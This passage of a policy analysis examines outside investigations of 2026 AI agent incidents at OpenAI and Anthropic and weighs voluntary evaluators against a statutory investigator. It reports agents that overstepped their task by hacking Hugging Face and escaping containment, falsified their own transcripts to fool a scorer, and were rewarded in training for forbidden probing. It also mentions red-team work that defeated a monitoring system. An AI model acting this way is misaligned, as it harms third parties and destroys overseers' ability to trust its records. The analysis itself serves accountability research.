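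Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be social engineering, while the agents around it were breaking into a company's servers. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

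The finding with the widest consequences is that at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, are false in places, because the agent had arranged for the record to show something other than what it had done. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records. The figure was about 50% under a looser definition that included some other kinds of interference with the scorer. The false entries the investigators found were small trials and easy to recognise. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and there were only rare and weak signs that any of them wanted to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but the agents were learning to falsify the same transcripts that human investigators read.

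Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out larger alterations that they missed. They think these are unlikely because an agent capable of a perfect forgery would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it depends on a search by Sol that missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board.

### How each visit changed the conclusions

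| Visit | Evidence available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI, then about 200 more; the full message board only late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, now with approximate times and with some messages matched to their authors | Better understanding of the agents' ethical reasoning; still very unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
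| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Main projects reconstructed, chief coordinator identified, false records discovered |

On the second visit, the investigators discovered that their transcripts were missing most of the relevant activity. They drew a random sample of messages from the board, and of the 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, only three came from agents they could find in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Their first two drafts had relied on these incomplete transcripts.

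OpenAI had picked those early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That is a reasonable way to find agents that were breaking in, but a poor way to find those that were planning, recruiting or working on how to deceive the scorer, which were the activities the investigators understood least.

The sampling exercise also seems to have affected what data OpenAI was willing to provide. On 3 August the investigators had asked for a much fuller set, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that the full set would take substantial time to assemble. On 12 August, after repeating the exercise, OpenAI told the investigators that it had collected a more complete set and invited them back. Outsiders are harder to put off when they can show that two thirds of the activity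 is missing than when they can say only that the data may be incomplete.

With the larger dataset, the investigators corrected some basic misunderstandings. They had thought PHASEONE, a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the chief coordinator's name. Until then they had not been sure that each name on the board belonged to a single agent. On this visit they also found the false records, which their first search for deception had missed. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it understood how the agents organised themselves only on the last day.

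If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would probably have learned that OpenAI's agents shared a message board and knew that their attack was out of bounds, but it would not have learned that some of the transcripts were false. That finding matters to anyone who uses transcripts to supervise agents. Two days were too few, and the gaps between the visits also helped by giving the investigators time to work out what to ask for and OpenAI time to collect it.

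The findings were not settled by 16 August either. The investigators still don't know why a large share of the agents, including every important coordinator of the attack, stopped early on 12 July. Late in their work they found another of the agents' experiments on the scorer and could not establish how it ended. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of their searches, including one on how the agents organised their teams. Each of their three visits overturned something they had believed, so a fourth might well have done the same. They call their answers preliminary.

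### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI also published a technical report on 26 August. At 37 pages it is less than half as long, but it covers events from 8 May to the end of July. It concentrates on how the agents got from one computer system to the next, what OpenAI's staff noticed and what the company has changed since. Wijk and colleagues explain one week in far more detail, mostly from the agents' side.

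Only OpenAI's report covers the root cause. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that, as training went on, the model probed its environment in forbidden ways more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents increased. Training had sometimes rewarded such conduct. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI believes that the message boards grew out of training in which agents work together through a permitted tool, which fits what its researcher had suggested to the investigators.

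This explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI has the data to support it. METR and Redwood did not check it. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their review. They also did not check OpenAI's reassurances. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the instructions and software used in its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI lists the firm among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers.

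The two reports disagree in places, including on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood as saying that the main reason was to learn how to trick the scorer. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to their view, since it acknowledges that many agents already had the right flag and carried on because of what they believed about the scorer.

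The disagreement about false records is more serious. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them, which they took to be the authoritative record. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use some other log, but neither report explains the difference. OpenAI had known of this finding since at least 19 August, when the investigators submitted a draft containing it, and it commented on their drafts twice before publication. The question matters because OpenAI now relies heavily on automated monitors to catch misbehaving agents.

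Neither report includes the exact prompt the agents received. Forlini noticed the omission in OpenAI's report and got no reply when she asked the company about it. The second of the seven questions asked for the prompts, but the investigators only described them. They said agents were told to use the specified weakness and that any other approach would fail, but did not say whether the prompt put outside systems off limits. A plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks in the UK institute's replays, so the exact wording could affect how blame is divided between the model and the people who set up the test.

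### The dispute over the scope

The best-known critic of the scope is Shlegeris, the head of Greenblatt's own organisation. He argued in The Indian Express that the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more.

A detail in OpenAI's report strengthens his case. The agents that regained administrator rights on 19 July, using material the earlier agents had left behind, were copies of a different internal model. OpenAI describes this model as in the same family as Astra, its next model, but with different final training. An outside investigation of that episode could have examined whether the problem was confined to one research model, now locked away, or extended to the relatives of a model OpenAI was about to release.

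OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator rights to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators' own evidence supports the second claim, but they were not allowed to check the first. Each reason makes sense alone, but they apply different standards. The end date suits an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, while the start date marks a compromise of OpenAI's own systems. By that second standard, the period should have run until 19 July, when the agents took over a research cluster, and might have begun in May, with the first message board.

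The cut-off also weakened the findings about the week that was in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the cluster that hosted it, so the agents could have deleted or changed earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those days to check. They also can't rule out that agents used their new access to rewrite old transcripts. The copy included messages from a later group of agents that had rediscovered the board after 13 July, but the investigators didn't examine them because of their dates.

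Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, objects to the secrecy. She told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, so AI companies could allow it too. Her comparison is a stronger argument against the redactions than against the dates. Some of the removed details, such as the agents' budgets, might well help a competitor. But intellectual property seems a weaker reason to limit the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts, since they could paraphrase the rest.

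One could also argue that METR and Redwood should have rejected these terms, or withdrawn once they saw how much they excluded. OpenAI could describe the work as independent even though it had chosen the period, agreed the questions and kept the right to cut the text. The investigators had some bargaining power, because OpenAI had announced the assessment publicly and a withdrawal would have embarrassed it.

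But if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's report, which leaves out the false records and gives a less accurate account of the motive. OpenAI also supplied much more data when the investigators showed that they needed it. The investigators published the terms and listed what they had not been allowed to examine, so outsiders can criticise the scope in detail. On balance, they were right to accept. They did their own analysis, but because OpenAI chose what they could analyse, their report should not be taken as an independent assessment of the whole affair.

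OpenAI has not publicly answered the criticism of the dates in detail. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that the collaboration set an important precedent, and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR also calls the exercise an excellent precedent. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's staff for being open with them during a very busy period, and think it is valuable to bring in outsiders while a company is still working out what happened.

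In a footnote to their report, they write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, but the footnote does not identify any of the judgement calls, so readers cannot allow for them as they could for a marked redaction. The narrow scope probably limited the damage, because most of the findings are about the agents, and the investigators had little reason to be gentle with them. The pressure would have been much stronger if they had been judging OpenAI's safeguards or its on-call staff's decision in June to let the test continue.

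## The case for investigation by agreement with the company

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and eight days later three outside researchers were in its offices reading transcripts. Their access didn't require a new law or a court order. METR sees value in involving outsiders while a company is still working out what happened. Speed matters because companies retire the models involved, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the attack, and staff forget why they dismissed an alert.

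Investigation by agreement can still be slow, though. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July and was assembling transcripts for METR in August, but it did not announce a signed agreement until 9 September.

Anthropic's own argument is mostly about depth of access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He says that most frontier research happens inside the companies, so outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast it is moving, and that reviewers get a clearer picture the more access they have. He was responding to a METR report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, for which METR saw test scores of unreleased models and interviewed researchers.

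The same reasoning applies to incidents. An official with the power to demand records still has to know which records exist. In August, OpenAI staff helped METR and Redwood Research measure how much of the record the two groups were missing. A company merely complying with an order would have had little reason to help.

Employees may also talk more freely to an invited investigator than to an official. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Someone questioned by an inspector who could penalise the company would probably want a lawyer present. The legal danger may be real, since Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, says in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details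 models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of hacking by AI agents files a criminal complaint. But prosecutors can read METR's report too, so a company that takes this danger seriously will also be careful about what invited investigators hear.

President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety and has signalled that no federal regulation is coming for now. Without an invited evaluator, an American company would therefore most likely investigate an incident alone. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack left out the false records that METR and Redwood found.

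### Precedents for later law

OpenAI and METR both called the August investigation a precedent. The hope is that companies and evaluators will learn by trying what an investigation needs, and that legislators can then require it by law.

Something like this may have happened before with safety plans. METR worked out the idea of "responsible scaling policies", which it was describing in September 2023. Under these policies, developers would strengthen their safeguards as tests showed their models becoming more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this approach. California, Illinois and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI, and the requirements at stake include published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. Legislators would have found it harder to require safety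 plans if no company had ever written one.

Another reason to practise before legislating is that the science is unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay she wrote in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI investigation, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly check, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. A law that prescribed the steps of an investigation today might well prescribe the wrong ones. However, Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. If most of the evidence from an investigation stays private, legislators may learn very little from it, however much the participants learn.

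Companies can also retreat from the precedents they set. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin objects that the third version of the company's responsible scaling policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk.

Another complaint concerns a leaked federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted. Wiblin reports that it would have barred states from requiring independent evaluations or incident reports. The draft would have replaced the state rules with federal ones, and thezvi thinks some of its provisions are good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also replied to Calvin at length, citing SB 53, California's AI safety law, as part of the company's record. Still, it is awkward to present voluntary evaluation as preparation for law while proposing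 to stop states from requiring evaluation.

### What METR asks of companies

On 14 October 2026 METR published its principles for working with developers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR may disclose whether the company used its right to redact and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what the company removed. This disclosure tells readers how much of a conclusion they must take on trust.

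Timely publication matters because a company that cannot veto a report could achieve much the same result by delaying it. A warning about a model loses most of its value once the company has released or replaced that model. At OpenAI, the report came out ten days after the last visit, which is fast for 91 pages, but the next company has no obligation to move as quickly.

These principles partly correct METR's earlier practice. When METR reviewed four developers' internal models in the spring, it gave the companies what it called a silent exit option, which let them leave without publicity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the need for good working relationships with companies influenced this choice. METR did send the participants a draft a week before publication, but as a notice, not a request for approval. Under the October principles, the public should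 hear about limits on access.

METR cannot impose any of this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and must negotiate with the companies they assess. METR can at least cite the principles when a company offers less, and other evaluators can use them to ask for the same.

### Anthropic's agreements with METR

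Amodei proposed a permanent arrangement in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors.

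An evaluator already inside the company when an incident occurs does not have to wait for an invitation to investigate, and may know the company's records well enough to ask for the right ones.

Anthropic put the plan into practice on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and Reuters reports that METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

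METR is in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is still developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to the middle tier's. Anthropic expects evaluators to have suitable expertise and to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

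So far METR is the only organisation in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. An agreement would make Hugging Face, one of the victims of the summer's incidents, an evaluator of a developer.

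The lowest tier would be a poor basis for investigating an incident, because an evaluator in that tier could not publish without the company's permission, and a company has most reason to block a report about its own failure. Anthropic can defend the restriction as a trial period for organisations it does not yet know, but an investigator new to the company might have to accept it even when investigating an incident.

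METR has worked under several different sets of terms this year, and they don't form a steady progression.

| METR's work | What METR could see | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, published 26 August | About 1,300 OpenAI transcripts, and conversations with staff, over six days | Could remove non-public information |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto publication or remove any part |
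| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, published 5 November | Internal data and interviews with staff over 11 weeks | Could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Anthropic's four incidents, agreed in September | Transcripts from inside and outside the period of the incidents, and staff free to share confidential information | No veto over findings on incidents, according to Anthropic in October |
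| Six embedded staff, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

The review published on 20 October came after the embedding announcement but was done under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new arrangement, and that they expect different terms in future. McCandlish points out that the research on the speed of AI development was also separate from the embedded programme. For that report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, under a right to remove any non-public information. It is therefore too early to judge how narrow the top tier's redactions will be in practice.

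The agreement on the four incidents is separate and has an initial term of eight weeks. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that METR would have broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information with it. On paper this is a clear improvement on the terms at OpenAI, where the company set the dates, because METR could check those other transcripts if it suspected that an incident at Anthropic belonged to a longer pattern.

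No report had appeared by early December. METR's list of publications on 23 November contained nothing on Anthropic's incidents, and on 5 December its home page still featured only the OpenAI investigation as work of this kind. If the eight weeks ran from the announcement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. The delay need not mean that anything is wrong, because METR had expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and the agreement called the term initial, which left room for an extension. But the best terms any developer has offered for an incident investigation have not yet produced a public finding, and what the public knows about the causes of Anthropic's incidents still comes from Anthropic.

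### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI committed to outside evaluation before the Hugging Face attack. In May it published a "shared playbook" for trustworthy third-party evaluations, according to Foxxe Labs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*. After Amodei's essay, it also promised something similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The UA.News report of this promise gives no number of people, start date or rules on publication, so the promise is much less definite than what Anthropic announced in October.

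OpenAI has done more than its promises suggest. On 22 October METR published the results of a project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. The August investigation had excluded OpenAI's safeguards, but within two months the company had let the same two organisations examine one of them.

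Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly cite this as progress. A company that has been through one investigation may be less nervous about the next, and each side learns how the other handles confidential material. METR had also done a similar project at Anthropic in March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities, so by October METR had a tested way of working.

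However, monitoring tests are meant to find future weaknesses, not to reconstruct earlier failures. METR has published nothing on two of the company's most troubling episodes, the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July and the months of activity on the German wiki.

### The White House accord and Hassabis's proposal

In late September President Trump met the leaders of the main American AI companies and presented the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had signed. The commitment is voluntary and nonbinding, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* criticizes. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. According to NPR, they also promised to work with "an independent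 external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices.

The accord extends outside scrutiny to companies that had shown less interest in it than Anthropic, but it covers investigation after an incident only indirectly. An auditor who assesses safety practices might ask how the company responds to incidents and whether it keeps complete transcripts. But the pledges that NPR describes do not require a company to bring in outside investigators after an incident or to hand over its records of what happened.

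Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a more permanent institution in July, an industry-funded standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and is funded mostly by its members' fees.

How much such a body could do after an incident depends on which of FINRA's powers it had. FINRA sets standards and also investigates. It can require member firms to produce records and their employees to testify, and it can fine or expel those that refuse. With powers like these, an AI body could have demanded OpenAI's transcripts from May as well as July. If it only wrote standards, it could tell developers how to log incidents and when to call in outsiders, but it could not make them comply.

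FINRA's authority also depends on the government. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. A brokerage firm that dislikes an investigation cannot resign and keep trading, but an AI company could leave a purely voluntary equivalent. Hassabis's model would therefore need legislation before it worked as FINRA does. Industry funding could still pay for far more investigators than donations do, and a common fund would weaken the link between any one company and the people examining it.

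### Whether better containment would be enough

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, thinks no new institution is needed. In his view, the incidents were engineering failures, and developers need better containment for the agents they test.

Others share parts of this view. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" makes good headlines but treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. It still accepts that the agents broke into outside databases and covered up cheating, and that software does not need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

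Anthropic's earliest incident fits the engineering account well. According to SC Media, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the exercise impossible. Unable to quit, the model found a machine on the open internet, took it for part of the exercise and attacked it. The possibility that the machine belonged to a third party came up in only 1% of the model's reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it never named this as the likely explanation. A closed network would have prevented the attack, and a working way to quit probably would have too.

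The engineering account is a weaker explanation for the cases of Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as a real company, and Mythos 5, whose successors declined to attack in the same faulty environment. Containment mattered in these cases too, but it does not explain why the models behaved differently.

Containment alone also failed at OpenAI in July, when agents found a new route to the internet within about a day of the company resuming tests with a patched Artifactory. OpenAI's engineers had repaired the container without understanding what the agents inside it were trying to do. A better container might have held, but the engineers would have had a better idea of what to build if someone had first investigated why hundreds of agents tried to get out.

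Developers are also not well placed to decide by themselves that a failure was only technical. According to the list that thezvi relays, Anthropic reached that conclusion about its first three incidents, told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the statement back. To its credit, Anthropic corrected the mistake through its own research, but by then legislators had received the less troubling explanation from the company with the most to gain from it.

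LeCun's position is easier to reconcile with invited evaluators than with inspectors. METR already exists, so a company can ask it whether an incident was an engineering failure without anyone creating a public body. If METR finds that it was, the engineers can improve the sandbox.

### How far a company can still limit an investigation

The main objection to investigation by agreement is that the company remains in charge. It can narrow the scope (as OpenAI did in August), end access when it becomes inconvenient, or never invite anyone.

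Reuters reported in the week of 12 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier dealings said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about the reviewers' independence, since the two companies choose them.

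This supports the objection, because two of the companies that praise outside evaluation most had asked for control over its results. But the same reporting contains evidence that evaluators can bargain. Another person told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks, and that week the company announced terms without a veto. METR had published its principles the day before. Publicity may have helped, though the talks had apparently begun to progress already. Reuters reported no similar change at OpenAI.

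Even under the old terms, Anthropic did not use its veto against criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the company that the risk from its models' misalignment was low, but said its report was far from adequate for confidently ruling misalignment out. They made only minor changes after hearing from Anthropic, and the company redacted nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Invited evaluators can evidently publish unwelcome conclusions. But outsiders should be careful with this record, because it includes only published reviews. If a company had blocked a review or quietly left a project, the public might never have heard of it.

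The objection about scope is now weaker at Anthropic than at OpenAI, since METR can look beyond the dates of the incidents. The remaining exclusions look reasonable, but those for customer data and legally privileged material could matter a good deal in a future case. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, with no customers involved. If an agent did similar damage while working for a customer, the essential transcripts might count as customer data. A company that puts its lawyers in charge of an internal inquiry may also be able to treat the results as privileged, and CrowdStrike was already assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers after the Hugging Face attack.

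The company can also end this access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and suspects that the plan serves to evade real oversight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also finds that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners. They are right about the difference in authority, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, while METR's six employees can stay only as long as Anthropic is willing to have them.

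The suspicion of bad faith seems less justified. Anthropic gave up a veto that it could probably have kept, at least for a while. Reversing course now would also hurt the company, because its chief executive has publicly tied embedded evaluators to his call for slower development and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. But it is unclear how long those pressures will last. Anthropic had already abandoned one set of voluntary commitments when it rewrote its scaling policy, and it survived the criticism.

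The objection is hardest to answer for companies that never invite investigators. METR has investigated an incident at OpenAI and is investigating one at Anthropic, but its work with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon has consisted of pilot risk assessments. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, although Moonshot AI has also had an incident. Companies that invite investigators presumably expect reasonably favorable findings, so a system based on invitations will tend to miss the worst cases.

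An evaluator also cannot ask to investigate an incident it doesn't know about. METR and Redwood had already published their report when the activity on the German wiki came to light. Embedded staff with a duty to report incidents might have raised it in June, but OpenAI had no such staff.

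## The case for a national investigator with legal powers

If a developer never invites outside investigators, knowledge of what caused an incident can stay inside the company. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. They proposed it in a Guardian article in September, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. The body would have the staff to examine the systems involved and could work with outside experts such as METR.

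Supporters of a national investigator argue that serious failures harm people outside the company involved, and that the company controls the evidence and can withhold it. They conclude that a public body needs legal power to obtain that evidence. Each of these claims is open to challenge.

Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that the attack on Hugging Face was less severe than a plane crash, though they call it serious and costly. A sceptic could say a permanent agency is a disproportionate response to incidents that are not known to have injured anyone, particularly if better sandboxes would prevent most of them. Arnold and Llerena attribute the limited harm to luck. The PyPI incident supports this explanation, since the number of systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package depended on who happened to download it during that hour.

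The claim about evidence is stronger. Tech Policy Press points out that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what reaches officials. In the New York Times story carried by The Indian Express, Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting is voluntary. Victims and bystanders hold some evidence, such as Hugging Face's logs and the German wiki's edit history, but those records cannot show what OpenAI's staff knew or how the company had trained its models. California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company told the state's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

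People can only press for an investigation of an incident they have heard about. Supporters of voluntary access can argue that public pressure works, since OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research and later gave them more data. But if California's figures are right, there was no such pressure over more than 50 losses of control, because the public hadn't heard about them.

The claim that a new body is necessary is the hardest to defend, because several existing bodies can already compel evidence. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Arnold and Llerena reply that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical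 facts.

California's experience suggests that they are right. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to supply evidence. He wanted to determine a developer's responsibility when its model does something unintended, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The state says OpenAI answered with a 14-page letter and no documents. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance, seeking an injunction and civil penalties, among other remedies. OpenAI says it has been transparent with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

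The lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to produce the documents. But a court will be deciding whether the company broke the law, and it could decide that without finding out why hundreds of agents joined an attack.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Arnold and Llerena take as their model the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise regulators as well as companies. Federal law requires it to investigate civil aircraft accidents and the most serious accidents in other kinds of transport, even without an invitation or a public outcry. Its investigators can enter the site, take wreckage and records, and subpoena witnesses. Aircraft operators must preserve the evidence.

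The NTSB brings organisations whose technical knowledge it needs into an investigation, usually including the manufacturer and the airline. It calls this the party system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is always a party to aircraft investigations. The parties' engineers join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, on subjects such as engines or flight recorders. Lawyers and insurers may not join. The parties help to establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but only the Board's members decide the probable cause.

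The NTSB also controls what the parties see. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and Boeing became a party to the investigation. That June a Boeing executive gave reporters details that were not yet public, so the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. At OpenAI in August, by contrast, the company controlled what the investigators could see and which details they could publish.

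Finally, the NTSB does not assign blame. It cannot fine anyone or order a company to change a design, and regulators and companies may reject its recommendations. Federal law bars claimants from using the Board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, so that people can speak more openly about their mistakes. This protection is partial, because claimants can still use many of the facts investigators collect.

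### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board has similar powers to investigate chemical accidents. It can enter a plant, demand records and question staff. It cannot fine companies, and the only rules it can impose on them are about reporting accidents. Claimants cannot use its conclusions in a damages suit. It has only a few dozen staff and an annual budget of about $14 million, so it can investigate only a small share of accidents. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

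The Board's history shows that passing a law would not be enough. Congress created the Board in 1990, but it did not begin work until 1998. The same law required it to issue a rule making companies report accidents, which it did only in 2020, after a court set a deadline.

Companies can also fight the Board's subpoenas. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply with several, arguing that the Board had no authority to investigate the accident. A federal appeals court ruled for the Board in September 2014. An AI developer could use the same tactic, and after four years it would have replaced every model involved.

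### What carries over to AI

The duty to preserve evidence would probably be the most useful thing to borrow. For AI, it would have to cover the model, the copies saved during training and the training data, as well as logs. AI investigators can come close to rerunning an incident, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, whereas air crash investigators cannot make the same pilot fly the same flight again. METR and Redwood could not run OpenAI's research model, which the company had locked away. An agency with the right powers could have required OpenAI to keep it available for supervised replays.

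Digital evidence is also easy to copy. A crash leaves only one set of wreckage, but an agency could copy a developer's transcripts on the first day and let a second team check the first team's work.

However, the copies are only as reliable as the system that recorded them. Pilots cannot open a flight recorder in flight, but AI agents sometimes gain control of the machines that hold their records. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. METR argued on 6 October that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

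Missing evidence is also harder to notice in an AI investigation. Anyone can see that a crashed aircraft has lost an engine, but METR and Redwood had to draw random samples before they realised that most of the relevant transcripts were not in their set. An AI inspector would therefore need to search the company's systems directly, because a right to receive documents lets the company choose what to hand over. Even a direct search cannot recover a record that nobody made. In the 737 MAX 9 case, Boeing could not produce any paperwork showing who had removed the panel at its factory.

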